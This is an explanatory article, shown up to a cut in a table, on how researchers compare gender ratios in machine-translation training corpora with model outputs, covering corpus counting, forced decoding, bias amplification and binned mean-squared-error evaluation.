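# Gender ratios in training data and in machine translation output: how they are compared and how target-side factors narrow the gap

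## Why must a translation system choose a gender, and where does the choice come from?

Languages differ in how they mark gender. The English sentence "The doctor arrived" can refer to a man or a woman. Spanish uses "El doctor llegó" for a man and "La doctora llegó" for a woman, and in French the verb form changes too: "Le docteur est arrivé", "La docteure est arrivée". A translation system normally produces only one version, although nothing in the English sentence indicates which to choose. Researchers have therefore compared the genders in systems' output with those in the translations used to train them. Some have also tried to narrow the gap by training a system to predict a gender label along with each word.

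The mismatch comes from grammatical gender, which sorts every noun into a class such as masculine or feminine and makes articles, adjectives and some verb forms agree with it. For things the class is arbitrary (the moon is masculine in German and feminine in French), but for people it usually follows the person's gender. *Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, places English between two extremes. Turkish marks almost no gender, so "O iyi bir arkadaş" means both "he is a good friend" and "she is a good friend". English marks it mainly in pronouns. Spanish marks it in pronouns, articles, adjectives and nouns, as in "Él es un buen amigo" and "Ella es una buena amiga".

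Human translators also have to choose a gender when the source text doesn't give one. Daphne du Maurier never states the gender of the cook in *Rebecca*, and the translators of the novel into five languages with grammatical gender each made the cook a man or a woman. Some wordings avoid the choice, though not always well. French "l'artiste" covers both genders, and "le personnel enseignant" (the teaching staff) can sometimes replace "teacher". A system can also offer both forms, as Google Translate has done for some short queries since 2018. The number of alternatives grows when a sentence mentions several people, and *A decade of gender bias in machine translation* (Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues, 2025) cites work reporting more than ten in some realistic cases.

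The source text often specifies a person's gender. In "The doctor arrived, and she apologised", the pronoun "she" calls for the feminine "la doctora" in Spanish. Anything in the source that fixes a person's gender is a gender cue, and a source without one is gender-ambiguous. Nouns can also be cues, like "husband" in "my husband is a kindergarten teacher", an example from *Gender Bias in Machine Translation and The Era of Large Language Models* (Vanmassenhove, 2024). Despite this cue, Google Translate used "kleuterjuf", a word for a woman, in its Dutch translation.

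### From training sentences to a single word

A neural translation system relies on a very large set of numerical parameters, not on a rule that doctors are men. Its developers adjust these parameters on a parallel corpus, a collection of sentences in one language paired with their translations in another. For example, *Faithful Target Attribute Prediction in Neural Machine Translation* (Niu, Dinu and colleagues, 2021) describes English-French models trained on 50 million sentence pairs from ParaCrawl, a corpus gathered from the web. Before training, software splits the text into subword tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones, so the Spanish word "doctora" might stay whole or become "doctor" plus "a".

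The model writes its translation one token at a time. At each step it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the source sentence x and the tokens already written. The probability of a whole translation y is the product of the steps:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, x)

For "The doctor arrived", the first factor, the probability of the article, almost entirely determines the gender ratio. If "el" has a probability of 0.8 and "la" has 0.2, the ratio is four to one, and the later factors barely change it because "doctor" is almost certain after "el" and "doctora" is almost certain after "la". For this reason, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT*, treat the article as the point where the translation commits to a gender. They found that the article and noun agreed in gender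 in 97 to 100 percent of the translations they checked.

The 0.8 comes from training, which adjusts the model's parameters to make the translations in the corpus more probable. Suppose an idealised corpus contains "The doctor arrived" a hundred times, translated eighty times with "el doctor" and twenty times with "la doctora". If p is the probability of the masculine version, the usual training objective is to minimise −80 log p − 20 log(1 − p), and the minimum is at p = 0.8, the masculine share in the corpus. Real corpora seldom repeat a sentence this often. A real model pools what it has learned from many different sentences, about doctors and about other people, so its probabilities may not match the share for any one noun. In most real corpora, as in this example, the masculine form of a profession is more common.

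Decoding turns these probabilities into one text. A common method, beam search, looks for a high-probability translation by keeping several partial candidates at each step. With 0.8 against 0.2, it will return "el doctor" every time, whereas a decoder that sampled tokens in proportion to their probabilities would return "la doctora" about once in five. The output can therefore be more lopsided than the corpus even when the probabilities are not. Vanmassenhove writes that, for an ambiguous word, a system generates the translation that its training data make most probable, but also calls it an oversimplification to blame the data alone, since the history behind the texts and how the model works both contribute.

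A cue shifts the probabilities if the model has learned to use it. In the 2026 experiment on articles, Manna and colleagues investigated how this works by switching off the attention heads (components that combine information from different words) that most strongly linked the pronoun to the translated profession. In one of their models, TowerInstruct, a large language model tuned for translation, they switched off four of 1,024 heads. In translation from English into Italian, this made the masculine article more probable than the feminine in 74.3 percent of the cases where the model had correctly preferred the feminine. Only 9.5 percent of the masculine cases flipped the other way. The masculine form seems to be a default, and the feminine a correction that depends on the pronoun. However, Manna and colleagues caution that they selected heads by direct attention to the pronoun, and masculine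 cues may work by another route.

### Faithfulness, correctness and fairness

In "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", "her" refers to the doctor, and nothing indicates the nurse's gender. Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer (2019) use this sentence in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* to introduce WinoMT, their test set of English sentences in which a pronoun settles the gender of a person named by profession. They criticise a Spanish translation that makes the doctor male ("el doctor") and the nurse female ("la enfermera"), though whether it is a bad translation depends on the criterion used to judge it.

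Niu and colleagues define faithfulness as preserving the training distribution of an attribute, such as gender, in a model's predictions. It is a property of many translations taken together. Suppose that doctors are masculine in 80 percent of the training translations and nurses are feminine in 90 percent. A faithful system reproduces those shares, so when a sentence mentions a doctor and a nurse, it will most often make the doctor male and the nurse female. Translators ordinarily call a translation faithful when it keeps the meaning of the source, but this technical definition compares the output only with the training data.

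A translation's choice of gender is wrong only if it contradicts the gender stated in the source. By this test, "el doctor" is an error, whatever the corpus contained, but "la enfermera" is acceptable, as "el enfermero" would have been. Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, measured defaults separately from errors by replacing "he" and "she" in WinoMT with "they". The altered sentences have no correct gender, so the translations show the system's default, which they call Prior Bias. In Italian, the general-purpose model Llama 2 produced masculine forms in 85.3 percent of the cases where their software could detect a gender, and TowerInstruct did so in 75.2 percent.

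Judging fairness, meaning whether the output treats women and men acceptably, requires a standard from outside both the source and the corpus. The 2021 survey by Savoldi and colleagues sorts the possible harms into two kinds. Representational harm occurs when translations make women less visible or tie them to less prestigious work. Allocational harm occurs when the service is worse for some people, as when a woman translating her own biography must spend time changing masculine forms to feminine ones. Employment figures are of limited use as a neutral standard. *Gender bias in machine learning* compares translations with British figures for 2023, when men made up 98 percent of plumbers and heating engineers and 56 percent of teachers in higher education. It classes a masculine "plumber" as under-representation and a masculine "professor" as a stereotype, so a translation can match the workforce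 closely and still count as biased.

A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. One that ignores pronouns and prints "el doctor" in a random 80 percent of sentences matches the imaginary corpus, but it gets the gender wrong in four out of five sentences about a woman doctor. A system that follows every pronoun and prints "el doctor" whenever there is none avoids these errors. However, it uses the masculine in ambiguous sentences more often than the corpus does, and women doctors appear in its output only when the English has a feminine pronoun.

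TowerPlus, another translation-tuned model, is close to that second system. In the attention-head study, Manna and colleagues tested it on pairs of sentences that differ only in "he" or "she". In Spanish it got both sentences right in 87.0 percent of the pairs, the best score of any model they tried. It also had the strongest masculine default, choosing the masculine in 92.8 percent of ambiguous cases. A model's accuracy on sentences that specify gender is therefore a poor guide to how it translates ambiguous ones.

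A system can be unfair even when each of its translations is correct. Vanmassenhove reports that "you are beautiful" was translated into French as the feminine "tu es belle", and "you are smart" as the masculine "tu es intelligent". Both translations are legitimate, and the objection is to the pattern. A system that split every ambiguous profession evenly between the genders would remove the pattern and satisfy one idea of fairness, but its gender ratios would differ from those of almost any corpus. People who agree about the harms may still want different remedies, and the 2025 review by Savoldi and colleagues finds no consensus on what an unbiased system would be.

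### Older models and two genders

Most of the studies that bear on faithfulness use bilingual encoder-decoder models. In these models, one part encodes the source sentence and another generates the translation, and developers train both on parallel text for a single pair of languages. These models are older than the ones most people now use. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the 36 systems submitted to the 2025 Conference on Machine Translation used large language models, and that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall. Google Translate now runs on Gemini models too, according to *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate* (Yao, 2026). More than a billion people a month ask Google for translations, most commonly from English into Spanish.

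Researchers keep returning to the older models because they can inspect the training data and count, for example, how often the parallel corpus translates "doctor" as "docteur" and how often as "docteure". Large language models learn mostly from monolingual text, in quantities that are hard to search and that developers often do not disclose. This makes their faithfulness hard to test, although their correctness and defaults are easy to test. Results from the older models may not carry over in detail, but the problem remains. In July 2026 ChatGPT translated "housekeeper" in a WinoMT sentence into Italian as the feminine "la governante", even when "he" replaced "she" in the sentence. *ConGA* (2026), a set of guidelines for annotating gender in translation, also reports a masculine default for ambiguous people in the two models it evaluates.

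Nearly all the measurements use two genders, and 105 of the 133 papers in the 2025 review treat gender as binary. A ratio of masculine to feminine forms leaves out "profesore", a Spanish form that some speakers use for non-binary people, and French "enseignant-e", which combines both endings. It also leaves out neutral paraphrases, which may be the best translation available. Researchers also assume two genders when they write "they" in test sentences to remove a gender cue. If the sentence is about a person who uses that pronoun, "they" does indicate gender, and both "el doctor" and "la doctora" are wrong.

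Masculine and feminine are also categories of words, not of people. Spanish and French writers use masculine forms generically, for someone whose gender is unknown or for a mixed group, so a masculine noun in a corpus does not always refer to a man. Some profession nouns, such as French "journaliste", have a single form for everyone, so only an article or an adjective can show which gender the translator had in mind.

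## How is a profession's gender ratio counted in the training data?

To compare a system's output with its training data, researchers first need a number that describes the data. For a single profession, Niu and colleagues use the training masculine ratio:

training masculine ratio = count(masculine) / (count(feminine) + count(masculine))

Here count(masculine) and count(feminine) are the number of times the masculine and feminine translations occur in the training data. A ratio of 1 means that only the masculine form occurs, and a ratio of 0.5 means that the two forms are equally common.

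*The Exacerbation of (Grammatical) Gender Stereotypes in English–Spanish Machine Translation* (Ondoño-Soler and Forcada, 2022) uses up to 1,000 sentence pairs per profession from the training corpus of a public translation system. For "teacher" in the sense of "maestro" or "maestra", it reports 871 masculine forms and 110 feminine ones. The ratio is the masculine share of these forms, 871 / (110 + 871), or about 0.89. Choosing which words to count takes most of the work and causes most of the error.

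### From 1,054 professions to 353 pairs

Niu and colleagues started from three lists of English occupations published by other researchers, which together contain 1,054 distinct gender-neutral professions. Some are single words ("singer") and some are phrases ("flight attendant"). A professional translator wrote a masculine and a feminine French version of each, and a second translator checked the results. The instructions were to use two forms of the same word wherever French has them. For "driver", that means "conducteur" and "conductrice", not "chauffeur" and "conductrice", because counts for a mismatched pair would reflect the choice of word as well as the gender.

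The two versions were identical for 193 professions, which left 861 pairs. Niu and colleagues then counted each French phrase in the 50 million ParaCrawl sentence pairs they trained their models on, with all text in lowercase. They dropped the 506 profession pairs whose two forms together occurred fewer than five times, which left 355. Many of these 506 probably fell short because a phrase of several words has to match in full. Finally, they removed "cook" and "flight attendant" by hand, leaving 353.

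"Cook" had to be excluded because its feminine French translation, "cuisinière", also commonly means a kitchen stove. Suppose a corpus mentions 60 male cooks, 20 female cooks and 120 stoves. The masculine ratio for people is 60/80, or 0.75, but counting the words gives 60/200, or 0.30. The profession would look mostly feminine when it is mostly masculine, and a model that had learned the right proportions for cooks would appear to be badly wrong.

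"Flight attendant" had two problems. The masculine translation, "steward", can also refer to a woman, so its count may include women. The feminine translation, "hôtesse de l'air", is much longer, and longer phrases tend to score lower regardless of gender because they have more token probabilities to multiply. This would have distorted the later step in which the model chooses between the two forms.

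Both exclusions are sensible, but removing only two of 355 pairs is light filtering. Ondoño-Soler and Forcada read the first fifteen sentences for each of their Spanish pairs and dropped the pair if even one sentence translated the profession differently. That check and a search for ambiguous words cut their list from 249 entries to 88. *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (2026) describes a French list and a Spanish list of 100 pairs each. The researchers removed by hand any entry whose forms were identical, ambiguous, obsolete, rare or not mainly occupational. The 353 French pairs cover far more professions but also produce more stray matches.

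### How much five occurrences can show

With five occurrences the ratio can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, and a single miscounted word moves it by 0.2. If the masculine share in French writing at large is p, the ratio from n independent occurrences has a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

If the true masculine share is 0.8, the standard error of the counted ratio is 0.18 with five occurrences and 0.013 with 981. Four masculine forms out of five are compatible, at the 95 percent level, with a true share anywhere from about 0.28 to 0.99. When the true share is 0.8, all five occurrences will be masculine about one time in three, so even a ratio of 1 from so few occurrences is weak evidence that the feminine form is rare.

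Ratios from larger samples are also noisy. For an evenly split profession, the formula Ondoño-Soler and Forcada cite gives a standard deviation of 2.9 percentage points with 300 sentences and 1.6 points with 1,000, about twice the 1.4 and 0.8 they report. A gap of a point or two between their Spanish ratios is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

The formula also assumes that the occurrences are independent, but web text contains repeated sentences, so one translator's choice can be counted several times. The Spanish corpus, for example, contained many versions of one advertisement for lawyers, each with a different company name and region.

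Niu and colleagues counted all the text their models learned from, not a sample, so a ratio of four out of five is exact for that text. But a model also draws on sentences about other people, so five occurrences of a profession may barely affect its gender preference. This makes a gap between that preference and 0.8 hard to interpret.

### Second meanings, mixed groups and rival translations

The stove is an extreme case of a common problem. Spanish "técnica" means a female technician, but it also means "technique" and, as an adjective, "technical", so counting every occurrence inflates the feminine side. "Letrada", a female lawyer, also appears in "asistencia letrada" (legal assistance), and Ondoño-Soler and Forcada quote a sentence that contains this phrase but translates "lawyer" as the masculine "abogado". Other words inflate the masculine side, such as French "distributeur", which can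 mean a distributor or a dispensing machine, an example from *Man Made Language Models?* (Doyen and Todirascu, 2025).

Doyen and Todirascu had a language model, GPT-4o mini, judge from context whether each noun referred to a human. Its answers agreed well with those of human annotators (a kappa of 0.86, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). A count of bare lowercase phrases has no such check, so it can mistake the verb "conseiller" ("to advise") for the noun meaning a male adviser, or the lowercased surname Boulanger for the word for a baker.

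Masculine forms are often used for mixed groups or for people of unknown gender. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez, 2026) examined the Spanish side of FLORES+, a set of sentences translated from English for testing translation systems. Of the 363 sentences with gendered references to people, about 60 percent used a masculine form generically.

No fixed correction could remove generic masculines from the count, because their frequency varies too much by noun and by kind of text. Müller-Spitzer, Ochs and colleagues (2025), in *Geschlechtsübergreifende Maskulina im Sprachgebrauch*, annotated 6,195 occurrences of 21 personal nouns in German press texts by hand. The share of generic masculines differed considerably between nouns, above all between those for roles that anyone may fill, like "Bürger" (citizen), and those of prestige, like "Minister".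 According to *Less than one percent of words would be affected by gender-inclusive language* (2024), masculine nouns for specific men made up 36 percent of the personal nouns in German news agency reports, but only 9 percent in a control corpus.

Counting a generic masculine as male is an error if the ratio is meant to measure how many doctors in the corpus are men, but not if it is meant to measure which word forms appear in the training data. The model learns to produce word forms, and "los doctores" is a masculine form whoever the doctors are. For this reason, Ondoño-Soler and Forcada count grammatical gender rather than the gender of the people referred to. Derner, Sansalvador de la Fuente and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias*, also count generic plurals as male, but on the grounds that the convention itself makes women less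 visible.

Including plurals can skew a profession's gender ratio, even when the aim is only to count words. Müller-Spitzer and colleagues found that generic masculines occur mostly in the plural, whereas a test phrase such as "the doctor" is singular. Suppose a corpus has 100 singular mentions of doctors, 70 of them masculine, and 100 plural mentions, 95 of them masculine. The pooled ratio is 165/200, or 0.825, but the relevant figure for "the doctor" is 0.70. Ondoño-Soler and Forcada pooled singular and plural. Niu and colleagues counted the forms that their translator supplied for singular English nouns, which should avoid most of the problem. Spanish also has doublets like "maestras y maestros", which add one to both the feminine and masculine counts. Ondoño-Soler and Forcada left these out because they were rare in the corpus.

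The count also depends on which words are included for each job. The French test set has one pair per profession, so if "driver" is "conducteur" or "conductrice", no "chauffeur" in the corpus is counted. Eluz, Limisiewicz and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Training Data Distribution and Subword Tokenization*, instead asked three native speakers per language for up to three pairs for each of 40 professions, and generally kept those that at least two speakers proposed. This gave 67 pairs for German, including both "Arzt"/"Ärztin" and "Mediziner"/"Medizinerin" for "doctor".

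The choice of word can change which gender a profession leans toward. In the Spanish samples, "dancer" has a ratio of 0.62 as "bailarín"/"bailarina" and 0.41 as "bailaor"/"bailaora", the words for flamenco dancers. Adding the two samples together would not give a valid ratio for "dancer". Ondoño-Soler and Forcada capped each sample at 1,000 sentences, so the sample sizes do not reflect how common each word is.

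### Why a count of French words differs from what the model learns

Niu and colleagues counted every occurrence of the French phrases, without checking which English words they translated. Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) also count this way in *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, a study of speech translation, and call the same fraction "prevalence". But a translation model learns the probability of a French word given an English sentence, which can be very different from that fraction.

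In an invented example, a corpus contains "acteur" 600 times, always as a translation of "actor". It contains "actrice" 400 times, of which 380 translate "actress" and 20 translate "actor". Counting all the French words gives a masculine ratio of 0.60, but counting only translations of "actor" gives 600/620, or 0.97. A model that had learned this corpus perfectly would give "acteur" a probability of about 0.97 when translating "actor", and anyone who compared that with 0.60 would wrongly conclude that the model exaggerates the masculine. The French count can also err in the other direction. "Policier" translates both "policeman" and "police officer", so the count overstates how often "police officer" becomes masculine.

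Word alignment software reduces false matches by pairing each word of a sentence with its counterpart in the translation. Ondoño-Soler and Forcada did not use it, but they excluded some false matches by keeping only sentence pairs in which the English noun and its Spanish equivalent both appear. Others remained. One advertisement was kept because it had "attorneys" in the English and "procuradores" in the Spanish, although the word that translated "attorneys" was "abogados". They add that the Spanish text looks machine-translated. If so, the corpus partly reflects how earlier systems translated.

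Alignment would not settle the matter either, because some of the English sentences contain gender cues. Let h be the share of "doctor" sentences with a masculine cue, s the share with a feminine cue and u the share with none, and let q be the masculine share among translations of the sentences without a cue. If translators always follow the cues, the aligned ratio is

r = h × 1 + s × 0 + u × q

With h = 0.4, s = 0.2, u = 0.4 and q = 0.9, r is 0.76. But the correct probability of the masculine in a sentence without a cue is 0.9, and a model that had learned to use cues would come close to it. The two numbers agree only if the share of men in sentences with cues equals the share of masculine forms in sentences without them. Niu and colleagues test professions out of context, so the right benchmark for their models is q, and the training masculine ratio is a stand-in for it. A gap between that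 ratio and the model's choices can therefore arise even when the model has no flaw.

### How far real corpora lean

Although these methods differ, every count shows a gender skew in the same direction. Several of the corpora below come from OPUS, a large public collection of parallel texts.

| Corpus | Source of the count | Items | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaCrawl, English–French | Niu and colleagues | 353 profession pairs | 325 pairs mostly masculine |
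| OPUS, English–Spanish | Ondoño-Soler and Forcada | 88 profession pairs | 86 pairs mostly masculine |
| MuST-C, English into Spanish, French and Italian | Conti and colleagues | Terms that refer to the speaker | Average masculine ratio of 0.68 to 0.72 |
| OPUS-100, English–German | Eluz and colleagues | Forms of 40 professions | Neutral, female and male forms at about 1:193:1845 |
| Four OPUS corpora, English–Spanish | Derner and colleagues | All nouns and pronouns for people | About four to six masculine words for each feminine one |

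The results are on different scales. For the French and Spanish professions, "mostly masculine" means any ratio above 0.5, so a pair at 0.51 counts the same as one at 0.99. The two Spanish exceptions are "nurse", with a masculine ratio of 0.37, and "flamenco dancer". Ondoño-Soler and Forcada found their professions by searching the corpus for phrases such as "works as a", while the French list came from outside the corpus. The masculine skew is nearly as strong in both lists, so the selection method is unlikely to have caused it.

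The German figures are stronger evidence on this point. In US labour statistics, women are the majority in half of the 40 professions that Eluz and colleagues used. Even so, 1845 of the 2038 masculine and feminine forms are masculine, a share of 0.91. The neutral count covers only forms with the inclusive ending "\*in", as in "Mechaniker\*in", which appeared just seven times in about a million sentences. Ochs and Rüdiger (2025), in *Of stars and colons*, found the same order for 131 personal nouns in German press texts. Masculine forms dominate, feminine forms come second and gender-inclusive forms are marginal.

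The MuST-C average is lower, but it covers more than professions. The terms include verb forms like Italian "diventato" and "diventata" ("become"), which Conti and colleagues counted wherever they appeared in the corpus. "Diventato" also agrees with masculine nouns for things, such as "il problema", so the ratio includes some forms that do not refer to people.

Derner and colleagues come closest to an audit of whole corpora. They used GPT-4 Turbo to classify the nouns and pronouns in two random samples of 1,000 sentence pairs from each corpus. On the Spanish side, the ratio of masculine to feminine words was lowest in European Parliament proceedings, at about 4 to 1, and highest in news texts, at 5.2 and 6.0 to 1 in the two samples. These figures correspond to masculine ratios of 0.80 to 0.86. They slightly understate the masculine skew because they count words like "persona" as feminine,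 even though it can refer to anyone. On the English side of the same samples, the ratios for words such as "he" and "she" were much lower, between 1.1 and 3.4 to 1. Spanish may well add masculine forms where English has none, though Derner and colleagues warn that they used different methods for the two languages.

Only 28 of the 353 French pairs are not mostly masculine, so there are few examples for testing how a model handles professions that lean feminine.

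## How is the binned comparison of training and predicted ratios built?

The training masculine ratio describes only the corpus. To test a model against it, researchers need a matching ratio for the model's output, and the method for comparing the two comes from image recognition. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, studied a system that labels a photograph with an activity, such as cooking, and with the person doing it. For an activity o and a gender g, they define a bias score:

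b(o, g) = c(o, g) / Σ c(o, g′)

Here c(o, g) is the number of images that show activity o with a person of gender g, and the sum is over all genders. With two genders and g set to "man", the formula gives the training masculine ratio, computed from counts of images instead of words.

Zhao and colleagues computed the score twice, once from the training set's labels (b\*) and once from the trained model's labels for images it had not seen (b̃). For cooking, women made up 66 percent of the people in the training images and 84 percent in the model's labels, a rise of 0.18 in the score. Attributing this rise to the model requires assuming that the new images have the same distribution as the training images, an assumption Zhao and colleagues state.

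To summarise all the activities in one number, they define the mean bias amplification:

(1/|O|) × Σ [b̃(o, g) − b\*(o, g)], summed over all pairs with b\*(o, g) > 1/|G|

|O| is the number of activities and |G| the number of genders. With two genders the threshold is 0.5, so each activity enters the sum once, for its majority gender. The result is positive if majorities grow on average and negative if they shrink. "Serving" went from 60 to 88 percent women (+0.28), and "tuning" went from 88 to 100 percent men (+0.12). Together with cooking, these activities average +0.19, but they are striking cases that Zhao and colleagues picked out. The mean over all 212 activities was 0.050.

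They also plotted each activity as a point, with the share of men in the training set on the horizontal axis and the share in the model's labels on the vertical axis. A point on the diagonal means the share did not change. Amplification moves points above the diagonal on the right, where men are the majority, and below it on the left.

### Scoring two given translations

Niu and colleagues made the same kind of plot for French professions. They used forced decoding, in which the model computes the probability of a translation it is given. They could not translate each profession and count the genders, because a system might produce a word that is not on their list, such as "chauffeur" for "driver". *How Grammatical is Character-level Neural Machine Translation?* (Sennrich, 2016) had used forced decoding to test English-German systems for particular errors. Sennrich paired each human translation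 with a copy containing one mistake, such as a verb in the wrong number, and checked which version the model assigned a higher probability.

The software looks up the probability the model assigns to the first token of the given translation, then feeds that token back in as if the model had chosen it. It repeats this for each remaining token. The score is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, which equals the logarithm of the probability of the whole translation.

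Suppose a model gives "chanteur" a probability of 0.36 as a translation of "singer" and "chanteuse" 0.04. Their log-probability scores are −1.02 and −3.22, so the masculine form scores higher. The remaining 0.60 probability covers all other translations and is ignored in the comparison. Niu and colleagues recorded only which form scored higher (the majority choice), so 0.36 against 0.35 would have counted the same as 0.36 against 0.04. They presented the professions out of context, as pairs like "chanteur" and "chanteuse" with no article, so only the noun marked gender.

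Every extra token lowers the sum, so researchers often divide the score by the number of tokens, as Vamvas and Sennrich (2021) do in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*. This can change which form scores higher. For example, a masculine form might be a single token with probability 0.10, and a feminine form two tokens with probabilities 0.16 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.08. The masculine form has the higher plain score (−2.30 against −2.53), but the feminine form has the higher score per token (−1.26 against −2.30).

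Niu and colleagues do not say whether they divided their scores by length. They used the Sockeye toolkit, whose documentation, AWS Labs' *Scoring existing translations*, lists a setting that turns off length normalisation. Length seems to have affected their scores, since it was one of their reasons for dropping "flight attendant".

A higher score also doesn't mean that the model would produce that form. According to *A Large-Scale Test Set for the Evaluation of Context-Aware Pronoun Translation* (2018), this kind of test shows only which of the given translations the model assigns a higher probability. In Sennrich's example, a sentence about the footballer Robert Lewandowski, the human translation had an unusual word order, and one of his models gave a higher score to a copy with an incorrect plural verb. When the same model translated the sentence itself, it used a more common word order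 and the correct singular verb.

### From 353 choices to fifteen points

The full procedure has six steps:

1. Score the masculine and feminine French forms of each of the 353 professions, and record the more probable one.
2. Sort the professions by training masculine ratio.
3. Cut the sorted list into 15 bins of nearly equal size. Since 353 does not divide evenly by 15, eight bins hold 24 professions and seven hold 23.
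4. Average the training masculine ratios in each bin. This gives the bin's horizontal position, t.
5. Divide the number of masculine choices in the bin by the number of professions. This is the predicted masculine ratio, p, and gives the vertical position.
6. Square the vertical distance of each point from the diagonal, and average the squares over the bins.

The last step gives the mean squared error:

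MSE = (1/15) × [(p₁ − t₁)² + (p₂ − t₂)² + … + (p₁₅ − t₁₅)²]

A bin of four invented professions is small enough to work through in full:

| Profession | Masculine count | Feminine count | Training masculine ratio | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | Masculine |
| B | 80 | 20 | 0.80 | Masculine |
| C | 70 | 30 | 0.70 | Masculine |
| D | 60 | 40 | 0.60 | Masculine |

The average training ratio is (0.90 + 0.80 + 0.70 + 0.60) / 4 = 0.75. The model produced the masculine all four times, so the predicted ratio is 1.00. The point lies 0.25 above the diagonal, and its squared error is 0.0625. If the model had produced the feminine once, the predicted ratio would have been 0.75 and the error would have been zero.

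The procedure averages the ratios instead of pooling the counts, so every profession has the same weight. If profession A had occurred 10,000 times, with 9,000 masculine forms, pooling would give the bin a training ratio of 0.89, but the average would still be 0.75.

Niu and colleagues report a mean squared error of 0.037 for their ordinary model, without target factors, and adding the factors lowers it by 11 percent. The square root of 0.037, about 0.19, is easier to interpret because it is on the same scale as the ratios. Squaring gives large gaps most of the influence. A single bin that was off by 0.5 would add 0.25/15, or about 0.017, which is nearly half of the reported total. Squaring also removes the direction of the gap, which only the plot shows. In the worked example, a predicted ratio of 0.50 would give the same 0.0625 as 1.00. Zhao and colleagues' formula keeps the sign, so it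 can distinguish growing majorities from shrinking ones.

### Why the professions have to be grouped

Niu and colleagues needed bins because they had only one English phrase per profession, so the model made a single gender choice for each. Without bins, every profession would sit at the top or bottom of the plot. A profession with a training ratio of 0.8 would miss the diagonal by 0.2 if the model chose the masculine and by 0.8 if it chose the feminine. Zhao and colleagues didn't need bins because they worked with roughly 60,000 images of 212 activities. Their model labelled dozens of unseen images for a typical activity, so the share of men among those labels could take many values.

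An error computed from such points would be lowest for the most lopsided model. For the four invented professions, choosing the masculine every time gives squared gaps of 0.01, 0.04, 0.09 and 0.16, an average of 0.075. Switching profession D to the feminine raises its squared gap from 0.16 to 0.36 and the average to 0.125. Choosing all masculine gives the lowest average of any pattern, even though a quarter of the training translations are feminine. Grouping the four professions removes this effect, because three masculine choices out of four then match the average masculine ratio in training, 0.75.

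Another way to get a fraction is to test each profession in many sentences. Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues (*Assumed Identities*, 2025) used a language model to help write an average of 22.5 gender-ambiguous English texts per occupation. They then compared the masculine share of the translations with parity or with labour statistics.

### Equal counts or equal widths

Cutting a sorted list into groups is also the standard way to check whether a model's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that events it gives a probability of 80 percent happen 80 percent of the time. Bins for this check usually have equal width, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. In *Posterior calibration and exploratory analysis for natural language processing models*, Nguyen and O'Connor (2015) argue for bins with equal numbers of items when most values lie near 0 or 1, because equal-width bins then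 leave too few items in the middle for a stable average.

Only 28 of the 353 French professions have a ratio of 0.5 or lower. With fifteen equal-width bins, each about 0.067 wide, those 28 would be spread over seven or eight bins, about four to a bin. If every bin counted equally, 8 percent of the professions would determine about half of the error. Weighting bins by size, as Nguyen and O'Connor do, would correct this, but the points on the left of the plot would still be very noisy.

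With equal-sized bins, the 28 professions fill the first bin and part of the second. The other points, at least 13 of the 15, come from professions that are mostly masculine in the training data. Equal-sized bins also make each point less noisy. If the choices in a bin behave like n independent draws, the standard error of the predicted ratio is at most 0.5/√n, which is 0.25 for four professions and about 0.10 for 24. Even 0.10 is large compared with a typical gap of 0.19. Nguyen and O'Connor used at least 200 items per bin, so their standard error is at most 0.035.

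Equal-sized bins lose detail where professions are scarce. The first bin covers nearly the whole range from the lowest ratio up to about 0.5, so its average may describe few of the professions in it. At the other end, several bins may be crowded together near 1.

The number of bins also affects the error, even when the model's choices stay the same. In the worked example, where the model always chose the masculine, one bin of four professions gave an error of 0.0625. Two bins of two have average training ratios of 0.85 and 0.65, which give squared errors of 0.0225 and 0.1225 and a mean of 0.0725. Four bins of one give 0.075. Errors are therefore comparable only between models tested on the same professions with the same bins.

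Calibration research has not found a bin count that suits every data set. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020), which tests image classifiers, reports that the least biased number of bins changes with the sample size, and that bins with equal numbers of examples generally give a less biased estimate than bins of equal width. This supports Niu and colleagues' use of equal-sized bins, but the result may not carry over fully because their bins contain the model's yes-or-no choices instead of true outcomes.

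### Keeping the probabilities

Bins are necessary only because the majority choice discards the probabilities. Gender preference keeps them:

gender preference = P(masculine) / (P(masculine) + P(feminine))

For "singer" in the earlier example, the preference is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.04), or 0.90. This is on the same scale as the training masculine ratio, so the two can be compared for a single profession. Forced decoding already supplies everything the formula needs. If s(m) and s(f) are the scores of the two forms, without division by length, then

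gender preference = 1 / (1 + exp(s(f) − s(m)))

and the majority choice is masculine whenever the result is above 0.5.

The two measures can rank the same models differently. Suppose that for the four professions in the worked example, Model 1 has gender preferences exactly equal to the training ratios, while those of Model 2 differ from them:

| Profession | Training ratio | Model 1: preference | Model 1: choice | Model 2: preference | Model 2: choice |
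|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | Masculine | 0.95 | Masculine |
| B | 0.80 | 0.80 | Masculine | 0.90 | Masculine |
| C | 0.70 | 0.70 | Masculine | 0.80 | Masculine |
| D | 0.60 | 0.60 | Masculine | 0.45 | Feminine |
| Average, or masculine share of choices | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.775 | 0.75 |

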